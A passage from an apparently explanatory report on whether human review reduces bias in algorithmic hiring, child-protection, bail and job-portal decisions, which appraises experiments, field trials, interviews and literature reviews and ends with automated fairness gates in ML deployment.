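| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
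| Moderately for the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always for the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI or with neutral AI, participants treated the groups about equally, and the difference between 41% and 54% for low-status jobs was not statistically significant. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were as biased as the recommendations, within the margin of error. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants' choices were slightly less biased than the recommendations. For high-status jobs, following every recommendation would have raised the rate from 49% to 100%, but it rose to 90%, so human review removed about a fifth of the bias. For low-status jobs, it removed between a quarter and a third.

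The 90% figure is a share of screenings, not of interviews. If white candidates get two of the three places in 90% of screenings and one in the rest, each white candidate has a 95% chance of an interview, and each of the others has a 55% chance. The selection-rate ratio is then 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.58. For the moderate bias, with a rate of 75%, the ratio is 0.71. The ratio could never fall below 0.5 in this design, because even a participant who followed every recommendation had to give the third place to someone from the other group.

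Any single choice in this experiment was easy to defend because the candidates were equally good. A recruiter could truthfully say that both white candidates deserved an interview. As in the shortlisting example, the bias appeared only in the totals.

The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 screenings because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants. The results therefore come from people attentive enough to spot an unsuitable résumé, who still reproduced the bias.

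Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were still influenced by them. Severe bias in line with stereotypes changed these participants' choices by only 4% on average, but severe bias against stereotypes, such as always recommending Black candidates for high-status jobs, changed them by 49%. A familiar stereotype may be easier to recognise, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. In a University of Washington press release, lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

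### Why the two results differ

In both experiments, a reviewer who ignored the advice would end up near 50%. The professionals in Europe moved about 5 percentage points from there, which looks like algorithm aversion. Under severe bias, the Americans moved about 40 points, which looks like automation bias.

The JRC researchers warned participants that the generic model might lead them to discriminate, whereas Wilson and colleagues told theirs only that they were interested in whether AI recommendations resembled people's and saved time. The warning may explain why the JRC professionals ignored the generic model, but not why they also ignored the fair models, which the researchers had told them they could use without discriminating.

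The tasks probably mattered more. The professionals had just written down what they were looking for, and saw a summary of it before they began. They compared two people on six characteristics, and could apply their own preferences in seconds. The Americans had four minutes to compare five résumés, and the four qualified candidates did not really differ in quality. Following a recommendation was an easy way to break the tie, and they gave up nothing by doing so.

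The format of the advice also differed. An overall grade of "+" or "−" with grades for each characteristic gives a reviewer more to disagree with than a simple recommendation does. The participants also came from different countries and occupations, and the professionals received money according to how well their choices performed. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

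A company can look to the experiment that more closely resembles its own review task. The shortlisting model in the earlier example scores 2,000 applications, many similar and most read in a hurry, which is closer to the American task. A bank officer who compares a few loan applicants on familiar criteria may behave more like the JRC's professionals. Both kinds of reviewer need checking, because neither group of participants directed its overrides mainly at the biased recommendations.

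### Warnings and bias tests

Everyone with a generic model in the JRC experiment received a warning, so there was no unwarned group to show whether the warning helped. An accurate description of a model may not be enough, because participants knew which kind they had and still followed the two kinds equally and rated them equally fair.

Wilson and colleagues tested a roughly five-minute exercise that some employers already use in training, the implicit association test. People taking it sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If they are quicker when pressing the same key for white faces and high-status words than for Black faces and high-status words, the test counts this as an unconscious association between being white and having high status. Some participants took the test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards.

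Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices. Black and Hispanic candidates did about 13% better for high-status jobs, and participants favoured Asian candidates about 13% less for low-status ones. The university's press release oversimplifies this as a 13% drop in bias. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on the overall difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the separate comparisons was significant.

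The finding also doesn't show that the test made people better at resisting a biased AI. The significant result concerned task order and job status, regardless of what the AI recommended. People's test scores did not predict their decisions, so the test may have worked by reminding them of stereotypes. If so, a simpler reminder might work as well. Participants did the screening right after the test, so training that a recruiter took months earlier might have no effect.

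Noticing the bias seems to help. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed that these were biased. Getting reviewers to notice is difficult, but a table of the model's past recommendations by group would make the bias easier to see.

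### Explanations that hide bias

Many systems come with explanations of their output, partly so that reviewers can spot errors. The separate grades in the JRC's models were one such explanation. A participant with a generic model could see a "+ +" next to "male" and a "− −" next to "female" on the same screen. The gender grades had only a marginal influence on choices, but the nationality grades led participants to favour Germans. So showing reviewers that a model used nationality did not stop them from following it.

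An explanation can also make matters worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately crude model that predicts who will pass the US bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

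The researchers randomly divided 83 people into three groups and showed them the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, and short profiles of similar candidates. These short profiles gave the similar candidates' actual exam results but not the model's predictions for them. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

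People with the fullest explanation agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people with the least information did. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule completely.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 83 participants. The researchers also deliberately chose an extreme model and left out the most useful facts. A vendor could leave out the same facts unintentionally, since real products often show accuracy figures and profiles of similar cases. A reviewer who sees the model's accuracy should also see the accuracy of a trivial rule, which in this case was higher.

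### Explanations that show bias

If irrelevant explanations hide unfairness, an explanation that measures it directly might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, gave reviewers a chart of how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group. The 48 participants, none chosen for legal expertise, decided whether to grant prisoners parole. Each participant made these decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with the recommendations plus the chart.

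The researchers designed the cases so that neither reoffending nor the model's recommendations were related to ethnicity or sex. They generated the charts from random numbers, with half showing high bias and half low, so the charts gave no real information about which recommendations to trust. The experiment tests how seeing a bias warning affects people, but it can't show whether reviewers would catch a model that really is biased.

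For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute gap between groups, such as the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black prisoners and decisions about white prisoners. The average gap was largest when people worked alone and smallest when they had the chart. The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer than unaided judgement.

That conclusion is doubtful because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. With few decisions, an unbiased person can easily show a large gap by chance. For example, someone who judges four prisoners from each group and gets three right in one group and two in the other has a gap of 25 percentage points.

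The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If an unbiased person is right 60% of the time, which was about the participants' accuracy in all three conditions, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / *k*)

where *k* is the number of decisions about each group. The table compares this estimate with the measured gaps in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
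|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Measured gap by ethnicity | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Measured gap by sex | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 28 | 20 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce about the same decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the measured gaps follow the pattern that unequal numbers produce. Comparing eight decisions from each condition would be a fairer test. Until someone does that, the experiment is not good evidence that the chart reduces bias.

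The paper's other results don't depend on this comparison of gaps. People agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked about the chart, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, even after watching a video about how to read it. They also found the system harder to use with the chart, and its usability score fell from 73 to 65 out of 100. Such a chart would take up reviewers' time and try their patience, and nobody has yet demonstrated a benefit.

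### Limits of online tasks

No one in these experiments lost a real job, loan or chance of parole. The JRC experiment came closest to real stakes because it paid the applicants whom the professionals chose, but the others missed out on only a few euros. Reviewers also didn't have to answer to a manager or face complaints from rejected applicants. Pressure from either could make a recruiter read more carefully, or make it safer to agree with the model every time.

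The tasks also kept human reviewers from using one of their main advantages, the ability to gather information the model lacks. The JRC deliberately gave its models only information that the professionals also had, and the professionals had nothing more. A recruiter at work can phone a referee or ask an applicant about a career gap. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed believed they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them no opportunity to make that kind of judgment.

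A session of 12 choices or four screenings is too short to show how habit changes the way people review. After months with a model, recruiters might learn its weaknesses, or they might stop reading the files. Records of real recruitment, such as those from Denmark, cover longer periods but lack random assignment.

The experiments also didn't measure how much delay a review adds. Wilson and colleagues limited reviewers to four minutes for five résumés, to match the pace of real screening. At that pace, one recruiter would need about 27 hours to read the 2,000 applications in the shortlisting example. None of the experiments tested whether reviewers would correct more of the bias if they had twice as much time.

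## Field trials and records from systems in use

Studies of real decisions avoid some of the limits of online tasks. Social workers, recruiters and judges who use a model at work often have information that the model lacks, and their mistakes can do serious harm. In a field trial, researchers randomly choose which real cases come with a model's output. Where a trial isn't possible, they can analyse the records of a system in use, but the cases with and without the model may differ in other ways.

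### A randomised trial in child protection

US child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect and cannot visit every family. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether a risk score helps social workers decide which families to investigate. Their trial ran for 17 months in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children from 2,832 reports.

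Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the new reports and sent an investigator to about 30% of the families. For a random selection of households, which included slightly more than half of the children, the team could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, and a score of 1 meant less than 0.5%. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. It did not use race or ethnicity, and it had no access to the new allegation, which the team read out before looking up the score. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

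Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. There were 166 injury-related admissions for every 1,000 children without the score and about 132 with it, a fall of 21%. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.

The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect into a "harm index". The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant at the 5% level. They had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not a way of combining them. A plain count of these visits fell by 13%, but a change that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The score probably protected some children, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

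When the teams had the score, they investigated different families but not more of them. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had no score. Yet having the score did not make the teams more likely to pick children with high scores. A high score reflects a family's history, whereas the law allows an investigation only if the new allegation would amount to abuse or neglect. The agency had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

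The score seems instead to have changed what the teams discussed. Their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and distinguished new events from old ones, each by about four percentage points. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

People made every decision in both groups, so the trial measures what a score adds to human judgement. It gives only indirect evidence about the effect of having people review a score.

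### Gaps between groups in the trial

Some groups of children suffered more harm than others to begin with. The table shows each group's average harm index minus that of all other children, in standard deviations. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would change the gap by at least as much as observed.

| Group | Gap without the score | Gap with the score | Reduction | Probability by chance |
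|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | 0.15 | 62% | 55% |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | 0.03 | 82% | 16% |
| Girls | 0.09 | 0.02 | 80% | 10% |
| Children in families on food assistance | 0.11 | 0.05 | 55% | 17% |

All four gaps shrank by more than half, but none of the changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how they used their statistical software.

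The estimate for Black children is the least certain, because the sample included only 170 of them, about 4%. The data are compatible with the gap disappearing, but also with it more than doubling. If the true reduction is as large as the estimate, a trial would need roughly 3,600 Black children for an 80% chance of detecting it. In a county with the same share of Black children, that means about 100,000 children in total.

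Grimon and Mills argue that the estimates are still informative. They first assume that any effect between a 200% reduction and a 200% increase in a gap is equally likely, then update that assumption with the trial data. A wider gap then looks unlikely for Hispanic children, girls and low-income families, but they urge more caution about the result for Black children.

They also compared how often teams investigated each group. This is a different measure of fairness, because an investigation can protect a child but can also distress a family that has done nothing wrong. When teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. In the main analysis, the difference among children with below-median scores was 43 percentage points (the paper's text says 60). When teams could see the score, the difference was about 2 points.

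That is a large change, but some of the subgroups behind it contain as few as 23 children. The researchers' preregistered analysis used the full 20-point scale instead of splitting the children at the median, and it found no significant reduction. The 13-point reduction across all Black children was not significant either. The finding should be replicated in a place with more Black families before an agency relies on it.

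### Estimating what the score alone would have done

Measuring whether human oversight makes a model's decisions fairer requires knowing what the model would have decided alone. The county couldn't test this because the law requires it to investigate some allegations regardless of the risk score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated it from the children whose teams had seen no score.

They sorted these children by the score that the model gave them and assumed that an algorithm in charge would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated. Each child then falls into one of four cells:

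| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without the investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the algorithm, since it treats every investigation the algorithm would have skipped as useless. For the bottom left cell, the researchers tried a range of values for how much an investigation reduces harm. For example, if a child's harm index was 1.5 and the assumed reduction was 0.5, they counted the child as 1.0. They did not let any child's index fall below the value for no hospital visits.

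Even against this generous estimate, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, unless an investigation reduces harm by more than a full standard deviation. That would be a very large effect, about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who didn't. The teams' advantage is small enough to be due to chance, so the exercise doesn't prove that they prevented more harm than the algorithm would have, but it also gives no reason to hand the decision to this algorithm.

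Estimating which children the algorithm alone would have selected for investigation takes fewer assumptions, because the selection follows directly from the scores. It would have selected Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than the teams did without it. For all four groups in the table above, the gap in investigation rates was smaller when teams used the score than it would have been under the algorithm alone, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

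The comparison has a weakness that statistics can't fix, because the model wasn't designed to decide by itself. Its designers built it to assist social workers and left the new allegation for them to assess. Any algorithm meant to decide by itself would need that information.

Grimon and Mills also considered a compulsory trigger, which would require the county to investigate every child with a very high score. When the teams couldn't see the score, children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a trigger might have protected some of them. The figure was only 0.1 standard deviations when the teams could see the score. They then found most of these children without a trigger, which would mainly have added investigations.

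### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

The best field evidence on hiring comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

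They measured the selection-rate ratio, treating everyone in the database as an applicant and each recommendation or contact as a selection. To make the AI's list comparable with the recruiters' choices, they counted only as many of its top candidates as the recruiter contacted for that job, usually between 15 and 25.

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all jobs | 0.699 |
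| AI's top candidates, jobs where the recruiter checked the list | 0.710 |
| Contacted from the AI's list after a recruiter reviewed it | 0.791 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used both the list and their own searches | 0.854 |

Recruiters who reviewed the AI's list raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791, a little over a quarter of the way to equal rates. The candidates they kept were still less balanced than those other recruiters found without the AI. After checking the list, recruiters usually searched for more people, and these later searches had the highest ratio, 0.876. Kaya and Bogers think looking at the recommendations somehow influenced the searches. Recruiters may also have already taken many of the suitable men from the AI's list, leaving relatively more women to find. The combined figure of 0.854 is therefore fairer to compare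 with the figure for recruiters working alone.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on a job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The AI's own lists show that the two sets of jobs differed. Its ratio was 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs together, so it must have been roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The skipped jobs thus started about 0.03 lower, and the difference between recruiters with and without the AI is only 0.041. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives it as 0.063, which matches the comparison with the later searches instead. Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the list for a random selection of jobs.

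The finding that recruiters improved the AI's list doesn't have this problem, since both figures come from the same jobs. But a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone treated women worse. Suppose a database holds 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In the building trades there are 200 women and 800 men, and in care work the numbers are reversed. Recruiters contact 120 people for building jobs and 80 for care jobs, and within each field they contact women and men at the same rate. In total they contact 88 women and 112 men, a ratio of 0.79, because more of the vacancies are in building.

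At Jobindex, women had the lower rate within 85% of the 87 job categories, so the mix of vacancies can't be the whole explanation. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, but 1.39 for executives and board members. These figures don't account for differences in qualifications within a category.

The portal's gender data was also incomplete because it had stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021. About 41% of the CVs included self-reported gender. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from the first name for another 36% and could not determine it for the rest. The method was highly accurate when they tested it on people who had stated their gender, and the trends were the same when they used only self-reported data.

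The records end when a recruiter contacts a candidate, so it is unknown whether the more balanced lists led to more balanced hiring. The balanced lists did not make candidates less interested, since the correlation between a job's ratio and the share of positive replies was slightly positive but close to zero.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people notice when a model is wrong. In 2016 Allegheny County introduced a risk score for calls to its child-protection hotline. As in Colorado, the score runs from 1 to 20 and draws on past records, and a person makes the final decision. The county also had the system flag any case in which a child's predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher. The call worker could send a flagged case for investigation without approval, but needed a supervisor's approval to close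 it without one.

For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the system often showed scores that were too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared cases in which workers saw similar scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher than the one shown, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions were usually justified.

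In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), the same researchers reanalysed the records with a method they consider more robust. They found that about 1,960 of the 2,850 cases that should have been flagged were not. Workers investigated these cases about as often as the correctly flagged ones, perhaps partly because most of the displayed scores were still fairly high.

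Workers may not have been as good at resisting false alarms. They investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and the investigations less often led to help for the family. There were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is plausible because only workers who doubted a flag had to persuade a supervisor.

The fault was also systematic. It mostly hid a family's past contact with public agencies, so some cases were riskier than their scores suggested, and a worker might have sensed this from the call alone. The records show that workers did not follow the displayed score blindly, but not that anyone realised the system was broken.

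Fogliato and colleagues also compared, by race, the shares of cases that workers investigated. For the last row of the table, they assumed that the county would investigate the cases with the highest displayed scores, up to the same total.

| | Cases with a Black child | Other cases | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the score | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the score | 62% | 53% | 9 |
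| Score alone (estimate) | 66% | 51% | 15 |

Human decisions produced a gap six points smaller than the score alone would have, but the gap was the same as in the workers' own decisions before the county introduced the score. Supporters and critics of human oversight can therefore both cite this county, depending on which comparison they use. The workers narrowed the gap by giving weight to other things, such as what the caller reported, not by overriding the score more often for one race than for another.

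The last row is based on the faulty scores, so some of the 15 points may reflect the database error rather than the model's design. Grimon and Mills report, however, that two other before-and-after studies of the Allegheny score found instead that racial disparities shrank when workers had the score.

### Judges and risk scores

Studies of American courts have been less encouraging. Many courts give judges a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing, partly in the hope of jailing fewer people. Fogliato and colleagues summarise this research as showing that large reductions in jailing rarely followed, mainly because judges differed greatly in how far they complied with the recommendations. They cite the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, among others, for both points.

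In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that the gap between the incarceration rates of Black and white defendants grew after the state introduced risk scores. One cause was that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. The other was that judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more closely than judges elsewhere.

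The second cause can widen a gap even if the score is fair and every judge treats all defendants alike. Suppose judges in two counties each release 60% of defendants, and a new score recommends releasing more. Judges in the first county follow it and now release 80%, while those in the second mostly ignore it and release 65%. If 80% of white defendants appear in the first county and 80% of Black defendants in the second, the release rate rises to 77% for white defendants and 68% for Black defendants, a gap of nine points where there was none before.

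Judges can also correct errors in only one direction. Fogliato and colleagues describe an older study from Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they became more lenient when the recommendation was too low. When reviewers correct only some errors, the effect on a gap between groups depends on which group those errors affect.

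### Why overrides narrow some gaps and widen others

The usual explanation for successful overrides, that people have information the model lacks, fits child protection well. In Allegheny County, call workers had listened to the caller and could open the full records, which were correct even when the score was not. Many had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records. In Colorado, only the social workers had information about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information out of the model helped because it reminded workers that they had something to contribute.

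Extra information is not enough, however. Judges also know things about a case that a risk score leaves out, and in Kentucky their overrides widened the gap. Extra information does not seem to be essential either. The AI at Jobindex compares the text of the CV and the job advertisement, which the recruiters can also read, and they still made its list more balanced. The professionals in the European Commission's hiring experiment also had no more information than the model, but they were choosing between strangers on a task they knew nothing about.

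Another explanation is group discussion, since a colleague may object to a prejudiced remark or notice a fact that others missed. Every family in the Colorado trial went before a team, with or without the score, so the trial can't show how individuals would have done. Grimon and Mills found some signs that the score narrowed gaps more in larger teams, but the agency did not assign team sizes at random. In Allegheny County and at Jobindex, one person usually handled a case, and the results were still less unequal than the model's, so people can evidently narrow a gap without discussion, though it may help. The Jobindex records might have made it possible to test whether it does, but Kaya and Bogers left out the 11% of jobs on which several recruiters had worked.

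The evidence that more time improves review is only suggestive. At Jobindex, the ratio for recruiters who searched alone was 0.687 among the candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that closer attention leads to fairer choices, and they suspect that lower ratios in some months reflect a heavier workload. But they did not measure how long recruiters spent on each CV. In Colorado, the score reduced harm mainly in cases that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. Teams probably discuss difficult cases for longer, so the difficulty of a case may matter more than the length of the discussion.

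Teams in the Colorado trial spent about 20 minutes on each report, and adding the model's score to their existing review made no detectable difference to that time. Adding such a team to an automatic decision would take much more time. Five people working for 20 minutes is 100 minutes of work, so giving each of the 2,000 applications in the shortlisting example the same attention would take more than 3,300 person-hours.

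Hiding a person's group might also prevent biased overrides. Jobindex removed names, photos and gender from its search results, and its recruiters narrowed the AI's gap. However, call workers in Allegheny County could see a family's demographic data, and their decisions were also less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. Rates at Jobindex were still unequal with names hidden, perhaps because the rest of a CV contains proxies for sex. The portal hid these details throughout the period, so there is no comparison with recruiters who could see them. Kaya and Bogers speculate that some recruiters try to balance their lists, which would be harder if they couldn't tell who is a woman. It is unclear from the paper whether recruiters saw the name once they opened a CV.

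The settings also differ in how consistently people use the model. In Kentucky, compliance varied by county and by the defendant's race. In Allegheny County, workers responded to changes in the score in much the same way for Black children as for others. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the job-to-job variation in the ratio, possibly because they all used the same search software. The three settings are very different in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that consistency is the cause.

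This condition is, however, the easiest for an organisation to check. If it stores each recommendation alongside the final decision, it can tabulate how often reviewers override the model in each office and for each group. The table would show both problems that Albright found in Kentucky, and producing it would not delay any cases.

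## What interviews, surveys and delivery records show about review and speed

A company can have all the records for such a table and still never produce it, because fairness work takes time that the team also needs for meeting deadlines and clients' requests. Researchers have studied this conflict by interviewing people at work, reading what companies publish, and comparing how fast organisations with different approval procedures release software.

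### What developers do when time is short

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who work on AI projects. Their experience ranged from six months to 18 years, their projects covered 23 countries, and most worked in teams of four to 12. When asked how they weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 said they left fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, including one who would deliver on time and tell the customer which fairness problems remained. Four put fairness first, even if that meant extending a deadline.

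Written requirements seem to strongly affect whether teams prioritize fairness. A data-science manager said fairness loses priority unless someone makes it an explicit product requirement, and a developer whose project had no such requirement said there was nothing to trade off. Adding fairness to the requirements during planning would take little time, and a later reviewer could hold the team to it.

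Most participants had no good way of knowing whether their models were fair. Twelve did little or no fairness evaluation, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. Only three used measures that compare groups. One participant considered a model fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. The hiring model described earlier, with an overall accuracy of 85.5%, would meet that standard despite its large gap between men and women.

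Requiring formal approval did not guarantee that developers measured fairness. One developer worked on projects that needed ethics approval, for which a regulatory officer prepared a document covering fairness, but the developer reported using no fairness measures, "only accuracy". Such an approval step can delay a project without giving the approver any fairness figures to judge.

The participants were volunteers describing their own work. Even if the 26 participants had been a random sample, a count of 16 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked what made fairness difficult, 12 participants named problems with data and only one named lack of time. Deadlines became prominent once the researchers asked about them. The interviews are good evidence that some teams drop fairness under pressure,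 but they can't show how many do or how much unfairness results.

### Where the attention goes

Two literature studies give a rough picture of which project stages get the most attention. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, used Google to find 65 non-academic documents, such as blog posts and industry reports. They sorted 202 passages about handling fairness into project stages. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, sorted 95 research papers by stage. The table lines up their categories, which match only approximately.

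| Stage | Passages in industry documents | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements or problem definition | 14 | 6 |
| Data | 30 | 25 |
| Building the model | 55 | 31 |
| Testing | 9 | 28 |
| Monitoring | 31 | 34 |

The passage counts do not add up to 202 because the table includes only the five most common categories. A paper can count towards several stages.

In both columns, choosing what to predict gets far less attention than building the model. The figure of 34 papers on monitoring is misleading, because Nepomuceno and Petrillo also list 30 of them under software testing and only nine under maintenance. Much of this research therefore seems to be about testing a finished model, and much less about monitoring one in use.

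In the industry documents, 112 of the 231 passages about the causes of unfairness cite the data, and 48 cite the design of the model. Yet passages about remedies mention model training and bias correction almost twice as often as data practices. Part of this gap arises because Nguyen and colleagues count some adjustments to data, such as giving certain examples more weight, as part of training. But reweighting existing records cannot replace collecting missing ones, which matters because biased training data caused most of the biased predictions in the experiment with 400 engineers.

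One likely reason for the late focus is that a finished model produces numbers, while a plan gives a reviewer only words. Another is that some researchers reuse existing datasets. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) examined 100 conference papers on reducing bias. Seventeen of them used the same set of US census records, and 15 used the data on defendants from the COMPAS dispute. The target in such datasets is already chosen, so a researcher who uses one can compare ways of training a model but can hardly study whether the team should have predicted something else.

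Both literature studies cover what has been published, not what teams do. Teams may not do the monitoring that a blog post recommends, and companies may discuss problem definition even though few papers address it. The counts are more useful as a warning that a company copying published advice will find many methods for correcting a model but few for deciding whether the target is fair.

### Who is supposed to do the checking

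Most proposed remedies leave the work to technical staff. In Hashky and Ragan's review, 97 of the 100 papers rely on data scientists or engineers. Sixteen give a role to policymakers and nine to the people who label data. Five involve experts in the field where the model will be used, such as doctors, and four look closely at the people who use the model's output.

The two reviewers also graded how deeply people take part. Low involvement means an engineer rebalances a dataset once and the system then runs by itself. Medium involvement means people make regular adjustments during development. High involvement means people make repeated judgements, such as reviewing recommendations and overriding those they find discriminatory. Deeper involvement takes more time, but the review can't show whether it works better, because only two of the 100 papers tested their remedy in real use.

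Hashky and Ragan left out papers that cover detecting bias but not reducing it. This excludes much of the work on auditing, in which outsiders have a larger part, so the 97% figure probably overstates how much the whole field depends on engineers. Still, a hiring company that followed the papers they included would seldom find a task for an experienced recruiter before release, even though a recruiter is more likely than an engineer to know that a gap in a CV often means parental leave.

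### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters have a task after release, but they may have less influence than they think. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who use text-generating AI for *Resume-ing Control*. Most were confident that they made the hiring decisions themselves and that AI handled only minor chores.

But in their accounts of a working day, AI tools drafted job descriptions, interview questions and scoring criteria, sometimes with little editing afterwards. The tools also filtered applications and summarised interviews. One recruiter said people very rarely went back to the full transcript. Another "almost blindly" advanced the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because the responsibility remained with the recruiter.

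Case review is weak when the reviewer relies on AI summaries, even if a person makes every final decision. Suppose a summary leaves out an applicant's two years of managing a team. A recruiter who reads only the summary will reject her for lack of experience without noticing the error. The AI also influences what counts as a good employee when it helps write the scoring criteria. A company could address both problems without reviewing everything twice by having a person approve the criteria before the job is posted and compare a sample of summaries with the original transcripts.

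More human judgement was not always an improvement. Several recruiters distrusted applications that looked too polished, suspecting that AI had written them, and relied instead on gut instinct or on how well an applicant fit the company culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this may bring back the prejudice that some participants hoped AI would remove. The interviews show how such bias could arise, but the researchers did not measure whom the recruiters selected, so they could not tell whether it did.

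The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of their participants, all of whom already used generative AI, so the group may be unusual. Still, the gap between what participants felt and what they did is consistent with the European Commission's hiring experiment, in which people's accounts of how much they relied on a model did not match their choices. Participants also reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Some of the time they saved went into training staff to use the tools and handling a growing number of applications.

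### Rules written as code

A company can save reviewers' time by turning some of its rules into a program. For example, if it requires a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 before releasing a shortlisting model, the program can calculate the ratio on test applications each time the model is retrained and block any version that falls below 0.8. This doesn't require a meeting, even when a scheduled job retrains the model overnight.

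*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on how to put principles such as fairness into practice in working systems, and gates of this kind are common in them. In one design, called "fail-closed", missing evidence counts as a failure, so if the company had no data on applicants' sex, the program would block the model. Another design requires light checks for low-risk models and adds a fairness evaluation and a person's approval for high-risk ones.

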